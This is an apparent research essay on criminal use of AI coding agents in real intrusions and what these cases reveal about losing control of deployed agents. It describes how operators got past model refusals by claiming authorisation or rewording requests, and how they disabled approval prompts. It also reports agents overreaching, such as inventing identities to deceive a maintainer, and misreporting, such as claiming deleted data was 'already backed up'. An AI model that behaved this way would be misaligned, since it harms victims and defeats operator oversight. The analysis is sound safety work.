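# What criminal use of AI agents shows about losing control of deployed agents

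## Why criminal deployments might be evidence about loss of control

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Companies use agents to write software and do office work. Criminals, political intruders and groups with ties to governments use them to break into computer systems, steal data and run frauds. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger, lists 289 reported cyberattacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or credibly may have. The AI assisted a human in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25. AI carried out at least part of the attack itself in 13 of the 80 attacks listed for 2025, rising to 79 of 177 in 2026. The ledger includes only published reports, so it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed or wrote up.

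These attacks are primarily a security problem, but they may also provide evidence about a different danger, that of people losing control of the agents they deploy.

In the first half of 2026, an intruder broke into a series of companies using two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI's Codex. The intruder ran them on someone else's server, and its owner found the files and gave them to security researchers, who published the case in OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. The intruder's instructions were short and vague. One was "recon this" (Help Net Security, *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, 2026), and a longer one was "attempt all three targets, I authorize all commands, don't prompt me" (HEAL Security, *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI's Codex for Exploitation,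 and Data Exfiltration Activities*). The agent itself looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. The files document breaches of at least 14 companies but don't confirm that the intruder made any money.

The agent mostly delivered the access the intruder wanted. But the intruder had told it not to ask, and lacked the skill to judge much of its work. If the agent had done something the intruder would have forbidden, the intruder might have found out late or never. Can deployments like this one show early how people lose control of agents, including agents used lawfully?

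### How an agent works

PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) describes agents as systems that work on their own to handle tasks for humans. Their tools separate them from chatbots. *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 empirical study of agents, lists code execution, file systems, browsers and external services, and notes that these let an agent perform actions rather than just describe them.

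The model only produces text. A surrounding program gives it the goal, a list of available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model writes its next step as a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program executes the call and adds the result to the record. The model reads the updated record and writes another step. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer, the budget runs out or somebody stops it.

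Suppose an office manager tells an agent to get the nightly backup working again. The agent reads the error log and finds that the disk is full. It could report this, move some files or delete them. The instruction is an *underspecified goal*, meaning one that leaves the agent to choose its own means, targets or limits. The agent makes many such choices in a long run, and each one affects the record it uses to make the next.

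An agent's *operator* is the person or group that sets its goal and runs it. *Operator intent* is what the operator wanted, as far as instructions, reactions and interests reveal it. It includes more than the instruction states. The office manager, for example, never mentioned the company's archive but would still be furious to lose it. *Oversight* is the human's ability to see what the agent does, approve it and stop it. Many agent programs pause before a risky command until the operator approves it, but the operator can switch the pause off or approve whole classes of command in advance. Telling the agent "don't prompt me" affects the model but doesn't change the program's settings, so it is weaker evidence that the pause was off than a record of those settings.

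### Loss of control and control failure

"Loss of control" has a strict meaning and several looser ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, uses the strict one. It limits the term to scenarios in which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. By this definition, an agent that a thief can stop by closing a computer window is still under control, however badly it harms its victims, because the thief controls it.

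Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control would require three factors together: capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. They distinguish loss of control from unintended behavior in present-day systems. In February 2026 they judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at the level required. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

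Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the same definition and divides the cases in which people could still regain control at great cost into two kinds. In *adversarial* loss of control, an advanced AI system intentionally undermines human control, such as an agent that seeks power because its developers failed to align it with human aims. *Accidental* loss of control has structural causes. A society may come to depend on AI systems so heavily that it cannot agree to switch them off. Many agents may interact faster than humans can follow, or compete for a resource such as energy or financial liquidity until they exhaust it. Countermeasures against an adversarial system have to escalate because the system adapts, whereas an accidental spiral ends once an automatic circuit-breaker cuts the connections that drive it.

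The adversary in this scheme is the AI system, not the criminal who runs it, so an agent that robs a company on its operator's orders is not an adversarial case. If anything, criminal deployments look like small-scale versions of the accidental branch, because one person is nominally in charge of more machine activity than they can watch.

A *control failure* is a much smaller event, in which an agent goes beyond the limits its operator set but somebody can still stop it. Some authors call this loss of control too. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) applies the term whenever an agent takes an action its operator has not authorised, the action changes something observable in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. Forbidden plans that the agent never acts on and attempts that the system blocks do not count. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control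 in Autonomous Agents*, calls such an event "scope escape", which is a better name. The office agent that deletes the archive meets these broader definitions of loss of control but comes nowhere near meeting the strict one.

It is unclear whether small failures foreshadow large ones. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at the research organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes between deviation, "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control, a term it reserves for outcomes that are both permanent and global. It does not count deviations as loss of control, but says that some contained ones may be "canaries in the coal mine". The case for studying criminal deployments rests on the possibility that their control failures resemble the early stages of something worse, even if the agents involved are not about to escape human control permanently.

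### Four kinds of event

Accounts of criminal agents run together four kinds of event, and they differ a good deal in what they can teach about control.

*Misuse* is when an agent does the harm its operator wanted. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mostly describes cases of it. In one case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for data theft and extortion, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They then collected login tokens from more than 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. State-linked groups also misuse agents. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators had Claude Code try to break into about thirty organisations, and a small number of the attempts succeeded.

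*Overreach* is an action that the operator neither asked for nor would have approved. For example, an extortionist might want a company's files copied but left intact, because a victim pays to get a working business back. An agent that wiped the files would hurt the victim but also ruin the extortion. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) reports a real case from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent invented online identities to pressure a real software maintainer, though nobody had told it to deceive people.

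Agents also fail or refuse. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the network company's security research group, described an operator who had an agent build a bulk-mail system. The mail failed a standard authentication check throughout the recorded period, and the agent spent much of its time fixing faults its own earlier changes had caused. Another operator wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model delivered the basic tool and only then objected, more and more firmly.

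Somebody else may also take over an agent. The Claude installation in the OALABS case had belonged to a software developer who used it for website work. The intruder broke into the developer's machine on 2 February 2026 and copied the entire server two weeks later. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, examined the agent tool OpenClaw and found that attackers could take over an agent without a break-in, by using web search results, messages and add-ons to plant instructions that the agent then executes.

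Overreach bears on loss of control most directly, because the agent acts against the wishes of the person in charge. Misuse gives some evidence about two of the three factors in Bengio and colleagues' account, capability and environment, but almost none about propensity, since the operator supplied the direction. They note that a malicious person could deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control, but an operator who orders the theft of invoices has not done that. A failure marks a limit of capability, and it becomes relevant to control when the agent responds by trying something nobody approved. A refusal also goes against the operator's wishes, but it leads the agent to do less rather than more. A takeover is a grave security failure but a poor example of a system beyond anyone's control, because a human still controls the agent, even if it is the wrong person.

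A criminal case is evidence of loss of control if, at any point in the run, the agent did something its operator would have stopped. Most of what makes these cases alarming, such as the number of victims or the speed of the theft, is weak evidence either way.

### The argument for early evidence

The argument for studying criminals anyway starts from the premise that they accept more risk than lawful firms do. A lawful firm has customers, auditors and insurers who punish recklessness. Someone who already breaks the law has fewer such restraints and can put an agent to work before anyone has shown that it is reliable. The OALABS intruder was even more careless, leaving complete agent installations with their histories on other people's servers and asking the same agent for help with a résumé that carried the intruder's full name. But one careless person is weak evidence about criminals in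 general. Anthropic also describes a Russian espionage operation that took great care to avoid exposure, with agents that constantly checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt the malware when they had. The premise is safer if it is limited to risks to other people, which criminals of every level of skill seem willing to run.

There is more evidence for the next premise, weak supervision. In August 2025 Anthropic described an extortionist who had disabled confirmations. One operator in the Talos study had approved 121 command patterns in advance, and the bulk-mail operator gave orders as brief as "u do it" and showed little interest in reviewing code. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, an investigation from November 2026, traces attacks on organisations in 11 countries to a single operator with twelve agents. That ratio suggests thin oversight but doesn't prove it, because one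 person can still check the few decisions that matter. In Anthropic's account of its 2026 cases, humans chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Even the bulk-mail operator regularly caught implausible figures and told the agent to explain them. Weak supervision is therefore a matter of degree and depends on which steps the operator watches.

Criminals also use their agents on live systems. Developers normally test agents in a sandbox, a closed copy of a computer environment where mistakes do no harm and the designers decide in advance what the agent can encounter. Real networks contain forgotten machines, odd configurations and other people's data. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports on a financially motivated actor who used a group of agents to compromise credentials belonging to third parties. At that speed,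 an agent's mistake has consequences before a human is likely to read about it.

The last premise is that criminals do not protect bystanders. A company that deploys an agent has reasons to keep it out of systems it should not touch. An extortionist who breaks into a supplier has no such reason to spare the supplier's customers, and often wants to reach them. The Russian operation compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests, and the traffic of guests in general went to its servers. The operators chose to harm or expose these people, so the examples show a lack of concern rather than accidents. But if nobody has restricted an agent's access, it will affect other people's systems when it strays.

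A formula from Bouke shows why these conditions could be informative. The probability of a scope escape at each step is *e* = *a* × *b*, where *a* is the probability that the agent attempts something outside its limits and *b* is the probability that its surroundings let the attempt take effect. In an invented example, an agent makes an out-of-scope attempt once in a hundred steps, and a good sandbox lets one in a hundred of those attempts through. Over an uninterrupted run of 100 steps, the chance of at least one escape is about 1 percent. Without the sandbox, *b* is 1 and the same agent's chance of escape rises to about 63 percent. In 20 of the 22 incident reports that Bouke audited, the environment allowed an out-of-scope effect. If criminals run agents with *b* close to 1, a tendency that a firm's safeguards would hide should show up first in the criminals' deployments.

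The argument extends to lawful deployments only if lawful operators are moving in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues give a reason to expect some movement, which is that competition may push those who deploy AI to cut back on safeguards, such as narrow permissions, when these add expense or delay. A firm that lets its agents run overnight with broad permissions and a vague goal has reproduced much of the criminal's set-up, even though it has no criminal motive.

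### The main doubt

Criminals change *b*, but they may also change *a*. If they do, their agents' failures would be evidence about criminal agents and not much else.

The agent's goal is one reason criminal cases may not carry over to ordinary deployments. An agent ordered to break into a company has to treat other people's barriers as obstacles from the start. If it then breaks a limit that even its operator cared about, the cause may be the task, which rewarded breaking limits throughout. In the OALABS case, the intruder had also presented the attacks as authorised security work, so the agent was operating on a false description of its situation. Neither condition applies to an agent that reconciles accounts or fixes backups. Bouke also cautions that the probability of an out-of-scope attempt depends on what the environment allows and what has happened earlier in the run, so it is not a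 fixed property of the agent.

The other reason is the choice of model. Criminals benefit from models that comply, and Talos watched one actor give up on a restricted model and switch to an uncensored one, which completed the task without objection. OALABS Research thinks others could probably repeat the 2026 intrusions with less restrictive models such as Kimi, a Chinese model family. Training a model to refuse to help with crimes may also make it more likely to stop and ask when a task goes wrong. If so, a model without that training would overreach more often than the ones lawful firms use. But a highly compliant model might instead follow its orders more closely.

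This second reason is stronger in some cases than in others. The OALABS intruder used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were ordinary commercial models, though no longer the newest, and together they raised ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions. The operations in Anthropic's 2026 report also ran on its regular Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. In such cases the objection has to rest on the goal and the false framing, because a law-abiding customer could have been using the same model on the same day. A fair test would keep the model and the degree of supervision the same and change only the purpose. If an agent with an honest task and equally loose limits overreaches in the same way, the criminal cases were early evidence of a general problem; otherwise, they were mostly evidence about crime.

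## Establishing what the agent did

An investigator has to find out what a criminal's agent did before comparing it with a lawful one. The operator is seldom available to explain, so published accounts rely on four kinds of records.

*Session logs* are the stored record of an agent's prompts, tool calls and replies. The agent program writes them to the machine it runs on, where investigators sometimes find them. The AI provider has its own account data, which covers whatever passed through its models. Security companies capture commands as they arrive on a machine under attack, which may be a real victim's or a decoy. Forensic investigators can also examine the victim's systems after the attack.

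No single record is enough to judge whether an agent was under control, because that requires knowing what the operator asked for, what reasons the agent gave, what happened to the victims, and whether any activity continued after someone cut the agent off from its model or the victim's network.

| Record | Operator's instructions | Agent's stated reasoning | Effects on victims | After the cut-off |
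|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session logs on a server | Yes, word for word, if the files survive | Usually | Only what the agent's tools reported back | No; the record ends when someone copies it |
| Provider's account data | Yes, for the provider's own models | Usually | Only what the agent's tools reported back | New attempts that the provider can link to the same operator |
| Commands captured on a victim or decoy machine | No | Only comments the agent wrote into its code | Direct for that machine, inferred for others | Only further attempts on that machine |
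| Forensic work at the victim | No | Rarely, in code left behind | Yes, in the most detail | Whether the intruder kept a way in or came back |

Both the provider and the agent program can record the text sent to and from the model, but these records don't include the results of a command unless the agent reads them back. If an agent starts a program that copies files all night, the records may contain only the command that started it. The victim's machine receives the commands without the conversation that produced them.

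### The OALABS logs

A good set of session logs can reveal a lot about what an agent did, as a June 2026 study by OALABS Research shows. An intruder had put complete copies of Claude Code and Codex on a server, so the files its owner passed on to the researchers included more than 1,000 agent sessions. These contained the intruder's prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' internal monologue and any policy violations. There were too many sessions to read by hand, so the researchers had Claude write a program, ASF Triage, to sort them.

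Sorting the sessions by date showed that some were months older than the intrusions and belonged to the software developer whose Claude installation the intruder had stolen. The intruder had used Claude in breaking into the developer's server, so the agent's own logs recorded the theft, and they indicate that both people were using the same installation. Attributing every prompt in the folder to the intruder would have wrongly included months of the developer's web design work. The number of attacker sessions is also slightly uncertain, because OALABS gives "more than 1,000" both for that number and for all the sessions it collected, some of which were the developer's. The directory also contained other stolen Claude installations in compressed archives, which suggests, as Help Net Security notes, that the intruder routinely took over other people's agents.

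The prompts show who did what. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*, the human supplied the targets, goals and credentials, and used Codex mainly for questions about the market for stolen access and to check suspicious processes on their own machines. For each successful break-in, Claude drafted a report that explained how it had got in and estimated how many dollars the data might sell for. In one session, it ranked the victims by likely ransom value in a document titled "Goldmine".

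Nine of the ten policy violations came from Claude and one from Codex. Most occurred when the intruder asked how to make money from the stolen data, and the models often recognised that a genuine security test would not involve selling it. The intruder reworded the requests and eventually got a list of options. The models probably refused more often than ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, or about 1 percent, would suggest. Codex registered only one violation, but VPNCentral lists several kinds of request it refused, including scanning live targets without authorisation and printing an API key, the secret code that gives a program access to a paid service. The ten violations therefore seem to include only formal blocks, not ordinary refusals in conversation.

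The researchers judged the intruder to be a novice because their prompts were vague and they were very careless. For example, the intruder confirmed their home IP address to the agent while investigating a possible break-in on one of their own machines.

Money may have changed hands even though no profit was confirmed, because a sale could have taken place in a private chat that no agent read, or after the server's owner copied the files. The figure of 14 breached companies also comes from the attacker's side of the record. It is a minimum for what these files document, and other servers may have held evidence of more.

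### The Talos collection

One intruder's logs can't show whether other operators work the same way, but Cisco Talos gathered logs from many operators for its August 2026 study. Wherever it came across them, Talos collected the prompt logs that programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on the computers that run them. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that the operators had exposed the files online by mistake (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026). Talos calls the result "a significant corpus" but gives no total. It sorted what it found into developing malicious software, scaling up criminal campaigns, and looking for software vulnerabilities, then picked cases to show the breadth of each. The study can therefore show that a practice exists but not how common it is.

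The collection is also uneven. For an operator who harvested credentials from 54 systems, Talos recovered standing instructions, settings, tools and output, but no conversation. In another case, the logs contain marketing emails that an agent wrote but don't show that anyone sent them. A third operator discussed running several agents in parallel under a controlling one, but Talos found no evidence that the system ever worked. A less careful account could easily have reported that the emails were sent and the system worked.

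Talos's first general finding is that safeguards gave little protection. Most operators got past them simply by claiming to have permission, and Talos saw this across models and platforms. Biasini was disappointed, but told Axios that the models also have to serve professional security testers. The case studies are more mixed than the summary, and show safeguards that were inconsistent rather than absent. Models frequently asked one would-be bug hunter for proof of authorisation, and in another case a model refused to run an exploit against a live website but helped with comparable work elsewhere. The sample may also overstate the weakness, since an operator whom a model stopped at the outset would have left little for Talos to find.

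The other general finding is that the operator's existing skill largely determines what AI adds. Beginners got tools that technically worked but that they couldn't extend or repair, while experts built effective attack platforms and found series of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic concluded nearly the opposite from its own cases, writing in September 2026 that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. The OALABS intruder's break-ins seem to support Anthropic's view.

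The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Breaking into a poorly defended company is different from building something durable or making money from the access, and the OALABS intruder has done only the first. But Talos judged skill largely from the same logs in which it saw the results, so its measures of skill and results aren't independent. A vague prompt may come from a beginner, or from an expert who has learned that vague prompts are enough.

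iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* covers an analysis of another exposed server, which belonged to an operation named Bissa scanner. The article's subheading gives more than 900 compromised organisations, but its text refers to more than 900 successful exploits. The two counts can differ because one organisation can run many vulnerable machines. Operators tend to record what they care about, so investigators still have to work out the number of victims from their files.

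### What the provider sees

An AI provider can follow an operator across machines and over months. Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Anthropic traced how an intruder used an API key taken from one victim to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks. A provider also sees attacks that fail. Most attempts failed in the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic detected, and organisations that were never breached might not have known they had anything to report.

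Stolen keys seriously limit what a provider can establish, because its records attribute activity to whoever owns the key. Anthropic describes a French-speaking political intruder who ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's keys and blended the traffic with the owners' own. The provider may also see only part of an operation. The same intruder's agents checked findings that came from different AI models, and a Russian-speaking extortionist ran attack agents through a model gateway on the operator's side. If an operator moves the work to another company's model after a ban, the first provider's record stops. A ban may not even interrupt the work, since the extortionist's set-up switched automatically to a victim's keys as soon as it had them.

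Even a complete transcript omits information that matters for judging control. Anthropic's Compliance API gives access to Claude Code transcripts, but The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) points out that the API misses local configurations, activity on other companies' models, and hooks (small programs that run automatically at set points in an agent's work). The missing local configurations may include the operator's approval settings.

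Outsiders also see only the provider's account of the data. Anthropic's August 2025 report, for example, paraphrases some of an extortionist's instructions in brackets, including the statement that the operator had disabled confirmations. There are good reasons not to print criminals' prompts in full, but readers then have to trust the summary. Anthropic says it chose its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical ones. It is fairly careful in describing effects. For example, it writes that intruders at an energy company *claimed* they could control the charging current of car chargers in customers' homes.

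### Commands and forensic evidence

Commands captured on a targeted machine show what an attacker did there. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), by the director of threat research at the cloud security company Sysdig, describes what the company calls the first documented case of agentic ransomware. In a ransomware attack, the attacker makes the victim's data unusable and demands payment for its return. The operator, whom Sysdig named JadePuffer, entered through a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and used that server to reach a separate database server. Sysdig recorded more than 600 distinct pieces of code arriving at the Langflow machine. Clark mentions text planted for the intruder to find, so the machine was probably a decoy.

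This record is precise to the second, but Clark says Sysdig couldn't see the operator's instructions to the agent or the agent's configuration. As a result, it is unclear where the Bitcoin address in the ransom note came from. The address is a standard example from developer documentation and also a working wallet. Either the model reproduced it from its training data, in which case the ransom would have gone to a stranger instead of the operator, or the operator supplied it. Clark can't tell which from the captured code.

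Sysdig was also watching the Langflow machine, not the database server. Clark's conclusion that the damage happened is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, because the code that passed through the Langflow machine included commands to encrypt and delete data, and later commands depended on earlier results. Sysdig never saw the agent steal the database's administrator password, and the commands do not show how the agent got it.

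An examination of the database server could have answered some of these questions. A victim's investigators can compare login records, file dates, network traffic and surviving backups to find out which data was copied out of the network and which was destroyed. They are also needed after the intruder's account is banned. The political intruder in Anthropic's report tampered with one victim's backups, so that restoring them would have brought the infection back. Banning the account doesn't repair the backups, so somebody has to inspect them. But forensic work at the victim reveals little about why an agent acted, and victims have legal and commercial reasons to keep the findings private.

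The strongest cases are those where an investigator can check the agent's log against the operating system's list of programs that ran. Sometimes a third party has records that fill a gap. In a Talos case about covert cryptocurrency mining, the mining pool's records showed payments to the operator's wallet. However, the recovered conversations did not connect the AI to the mining software, so the payments alone could not show that the AI was involved in the mining.

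### Grading a claim of autonomy

"Autonomous" can mean that a model wrote the code, that it chose the next step, that nobody was watching, or that no human took part at any stage. Each meaning needs separate evidence, and a grade should first specify which stages of the attack the claim covers. Clark's post describes an extortion operation "driven end-to-end" by a language model. In an interview for CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, he added that a human had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. CyberScoop also reports that the unexplained password suggests a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in. Clark's two descriptions can both be right if "end-to-end" starts at the later break-in, but only the steps after that point could then count as autonomous.

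Where session logs exist, the next step is to count and read the human prompts. Binalyze's *AI Sessions*, the documentation for a forensic tool, explains that a session's header shows when the agent ran, on which project, and how many prompts and tool calls there were. A high ratio of tool calls to prompts means that the agent chose many steps between instructions. In one Talos case, an agent performed more than 4,200 tool actions over two sessions, while the operator mostly supplied a goal, credentials or an occasional hint. The content of the prompts matters too, since an operator can type often without deciding anything. The security company CloudSEK recovered human-typed prompts from the transcripts of agents that ran with every approval switched off, and their operator was still assigning tasks and monitoring progress through a messaging app. This test doesn't work on captured commands,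 because that record would contain no prompts whether or not a human was giving orders.

Timing can partly fill the gap. JadePuffer's agent replaced a failed login with a working fix in 31 seconds, faster than a person could plausibly diagnose the error and write the code. Speed alone is poor evidence, because an ordinary script can retry a command in a fraction of a second. A fast correction is better evidence if it fits the particular error and nobody is likely to have prepared it. Clark gives several examples. In one, a server answered in a different data format from the one the agent had requested, and the next piece of code read the new format. Such corrections are good evidence that a model composed the commands during the attack, but much weaker evidence that nobody was supervising, since half a minute is long enough for a person to glance at a proposed fix and approve it.

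JadePuffer's code was full of comments giving reasons for each action, including which databases were most worth destroying. These comments suggest that a model wrote the code, because language models add such comments by default and people rarely annotate commands they will use only once. The comments do not show when the model wrote the code or who launched it. An operator could have a model write a complete attack program and run it days later with no model involved. The credential harvester in the Talos study came close to this, with AI-assisted tools working through a list of 9,180 hosts much as any conventional scanner would.

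A grader should then try to explain the evidence without a live agent. A fixed script would take the same steps in the same order against different victims and fail in the same places. A person using a chatbot as an assistant would produce model-written code, but with pauses for reading and copying. A script written in advance by a model would contain chatty comments and handle only the errors the model had anticipated. A quick, sensible response to something unpredictable best distinguishes a live agent from all three. Clark reports one such response, in which the agent read the planted text and took an action that made sense only if it had understood the text, and says this happened again in sessions weeks apart. This may be the best evidence against a fixed script, but the post includes neither the text nor the action, so outsiders can't check it.

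On this reading, JadePuffer gets a high grade for the model choosing and correcting its own steps after launch. It gets no grade for the absence of a human observer, because there is no evidence about that. The OALABS case looks less autonomous because a person kept typing instructions, but it is better evidence about control, since the logs show both what the person asked for and what the agent did in response. Totals, such as the 25 attacks that the public ledger lists as run by AI alone, are only as reliable as the grading of each entry.

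### Statements by agents and vendors

An agent's statement that it did something is not proof that it did. Before deleting databases, JadePuffer's agent wrote in a comment that the data was "already backed up" to another server. Clark found no evidence of a backup there and treats the comment as the agent's assertion. Anyone who believed the comment would have reported a theft in which the data might be recoverable, but the evidence supports only destruction. The dollar values in the OALABS intruder's reports call for the same caution, because no buyer had offered those amounts.

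It helps to separate the model's own text from tool output in a session log. If the agent writes that it copied a file, a directory listing that shows the file is better evidence than the agent's statement. Tool output can also mislead, because agents write many of the programs that produce it. Several pieces of JadePuffer's code ended by printing a word such as "OK" or "Cleaned". The agent chose the word before the code ran, so the word shows at most that the program reached that line. According to Clark, one of the agent's attempts to delete a database failed silently. The model's stated reasoning can mislead too, since a model can produce a plausible explanation that had little to do with what it did.

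The publishers of these cases also have interests. Sysdig sells tools for detecting attacks as they happen, and Clark recommends using such tools. In May 2026, before the JadePuffer report, Alger (2026) relayed a finding by Sysdig's researchers that AI had entirely driven a different intrusion. Two such announcements in about five weeks may mean that Sysdig is good at spotting agents or that it is quick to call an attack autonomous, and probably some of both. Cisco sells security products too, and Anthropic benefits from appearing vigilant and from its models seeming powerful. These interests don't make the findings false. Sysdig published the code and timestamps for its central example, so others can test the argument, and Clark volunteered several of the doubts about it.

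Repeated accounts of an incident add little support when they rely on the same evidence. WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356)* says that JadePuffer's agent worked "without human intervention", but also that most of what is known about the case comes from Sysdig. The entry therefore adds little independent support, and it omits the human who chose the victim and set up the servers. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) is more sceptical and traces accountability back to the person behind the agent. But Expel is a security firm commenting on the same Sysdig research, and it adds no observations of its own.

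## Judging how much oversight the operator kept

Treating criminal deployments as early evidence of lost control makes sense only if criminals supervise their agents weakly. Headlines often describe operations as "autonomous" or "unattended" when a person was still assigning tasks. A usable measure of oversight has to be based on what investigators can find in logs and settings files.

### A scale with observable marks

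Operators leave different traces depending on whether they direct each step, approve the key steps, set a goal and read the results, or let the agent run on a schedule.

| Oversight | What the human does | Marks in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step direction | Decides each action or small group of actions | A human prompt before nearly every tool call, with pauses long enough to read the last result |
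| Approval of key steps | Lets the agent work but decides at set points, such as a new target or a deletion | The agent stops and waits; the human sometimes refuses or changes the request |
| Goal and results | Names an outcome and reads what comes back | Approvals off or granted in bulk; long runs of tool calls between prompts; later prompts that react to the agent's summaries |
| Schedule | Sets up a recurring job and leaves it | A timer starts the session; it contains no human prompt; the output goes to a file, database or website |

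Each stage of an operation gets its own grade, because the same operator may watch a break-in closely and leave the copying of files to a timer. Settings alone are not enough to assign a grade, since an operator can leave approval requests on and accept each one within a second without checking it, or turn them off and still read every line of output. An operator's prompt that responds to something the agent has just done is better evidence of oversight, because somebody must have read the output to write it.

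The scale doesn't record who held which power, so an investigator also has to ask who chose the targets, who approved destructive acts (those that delete, alter or lock something), who could stop the agent, and who would have noticed a fault. These can be different parties. For example, an AI provider can stop an agent without having chosen any of its targets, and an operator who picks every target may know little about what the agent does after reaching them.

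### Anthropic's cases from 2025 and 2026

The data extortionist in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) is an early case near the low-oversight end of the scale. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The operator wrote a cover story, preferred methods and a scheme for ranking targets into a standing instruction file, which Claude Code reads when it starts work. Anthropic calls the file "simply a preferential guide". The agent still decided how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the threats. It also analysed stolen financial records to set the ransoms, which mostly ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

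This operator belongs under "goal and results", because confirmations were off and the agent had orders to move on to the next victim when it finished. The operator still supplied login details to start from, and the agent drew up "profit plans" with several ways to make money from each victim, which suggests somebody was going to choose between them. But Anthropic writes that AI made both strategic and tactical decisions about targeting and monetisation. Both could be true if the operator usually accepted the agent's recommendation. The sample documents can't settle this, because Anthropic labels them as simulated.

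A year later, Anthropic described a range of arrangements. It wrote that by September 2026, the operating model it had documented in a suspected state-sponsored campaign in November 2025 had spread to every class of actor it investigated. Anthropic gives each group of malicious users a number with the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group".

The Russian espionage operation (GTG-20006), which targeted more than 20 organisations, falls in two places on the scale. A human made each targeting decision and then directed agents as they ran commands on victims' systems. This is roughly approval of key steps, though Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone approved individual commands. Scheduled jobs, however, renewed stolen access tokens and copied victims' cloud storage with no human involved, and in the automated phishing workflows the human stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. These operators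 were careful, so loose oversight isn't always a sign of carelessness. They may have judged that renewing a token, like running a nightly backup, needs no supervision.

Chinese-speaking operators in a group called GTG-10007 ran thirteen agents on a schedule to download material from target websites, including publicly accessible US military and government pages. Another program summarised and scored the material for a distribution portal. Collection and research into software vulnerabilities both continued while the operators were away, but the operators took part again when the group broke into a network. Two of the operators were undergraduates at a Chinese university. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says the collection matched state intelligence priorities, but this doesn't show that a state directed it.

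The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014) fit "goal and results" more closely. According to Anthropic, they gave the agent a general goal, such as using a particular login or retrieving data from a broad set of targets. The agent examined its surroundings, wrote and ran scripts, summarised what it found and repeated the cycle until the task was complete. One affiliate used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million distinct Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. The affiliate could read verified finds in a Telegram group in real time, but nobody could have followed the search itself.

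The Russian-speaking extortionist (GTG-50020) had one workflow that Anthropic calls human-directed and another it calls autonomous. In the first, the operator kept a scope file for each target and launched parallel agents to explore and attack it. The workflow retested their findings and added the confirmed ones to a report. In the second, worker agents probed web applications on live systems without human supervision and could exploit any weaknesses they found. Even the human-directed workflow counts as "goal and results" by the marks in the table, because the operator put most of the direction into a file before the run began. The scope file still matters because it sets a written limit for the agents and lets an investigator check their actions against it.

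Anthropic counts the French-speaking political intruder (GTG-50029) among the most autonomous cases. The intruder used sub-agents to explore targets, review code and check findings, but also developed and debugged a new break-in method with Claude in a live session and built tools on the spot for particular victims. The campaign tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14. A single autonomy grade would not distinguish the hours when the intruder was at the keyboard from the hours when agents worked through a database alone.

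### Cases with the approvals removed

The credential harvester in the Cisco Talos study is the clearest example of approval in bulk. The operator approved 121 command patterns in advance, including live checks of stolen credentials against the services that issued them. In an instruction file, the operator told the agent to "exhaust ALL possibilities per service" and to launch at least three research agents before writing code for any service. The file also required an audit log and separate files for valid and invalid credentials, and said that incomplete credentials must never be "silently ignored". The operator had largely stopped approving individual commands but had prepared to check the results. The best guess is therefore "goal and results", though Cisco Talos did not have the operator's conversations with the agent and could not see how often the operator intervened.

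An intrusion into Thailand's finance ministry in mid-2026 shows why an agent's settings can be misleading about how much oversight its operator kept. The operator used Hermes, an open-source agent program with a "YOLO" mode that skips the approval prompts for dangerous commands. The security company Hunt.io found 585 of the operator's files on an exposed server in Hong Kong and described the case in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026). *Нейросеть с доступом ко всему* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, reports that Hunt.io has low to medium confidence that the group is Chinese-speaking.

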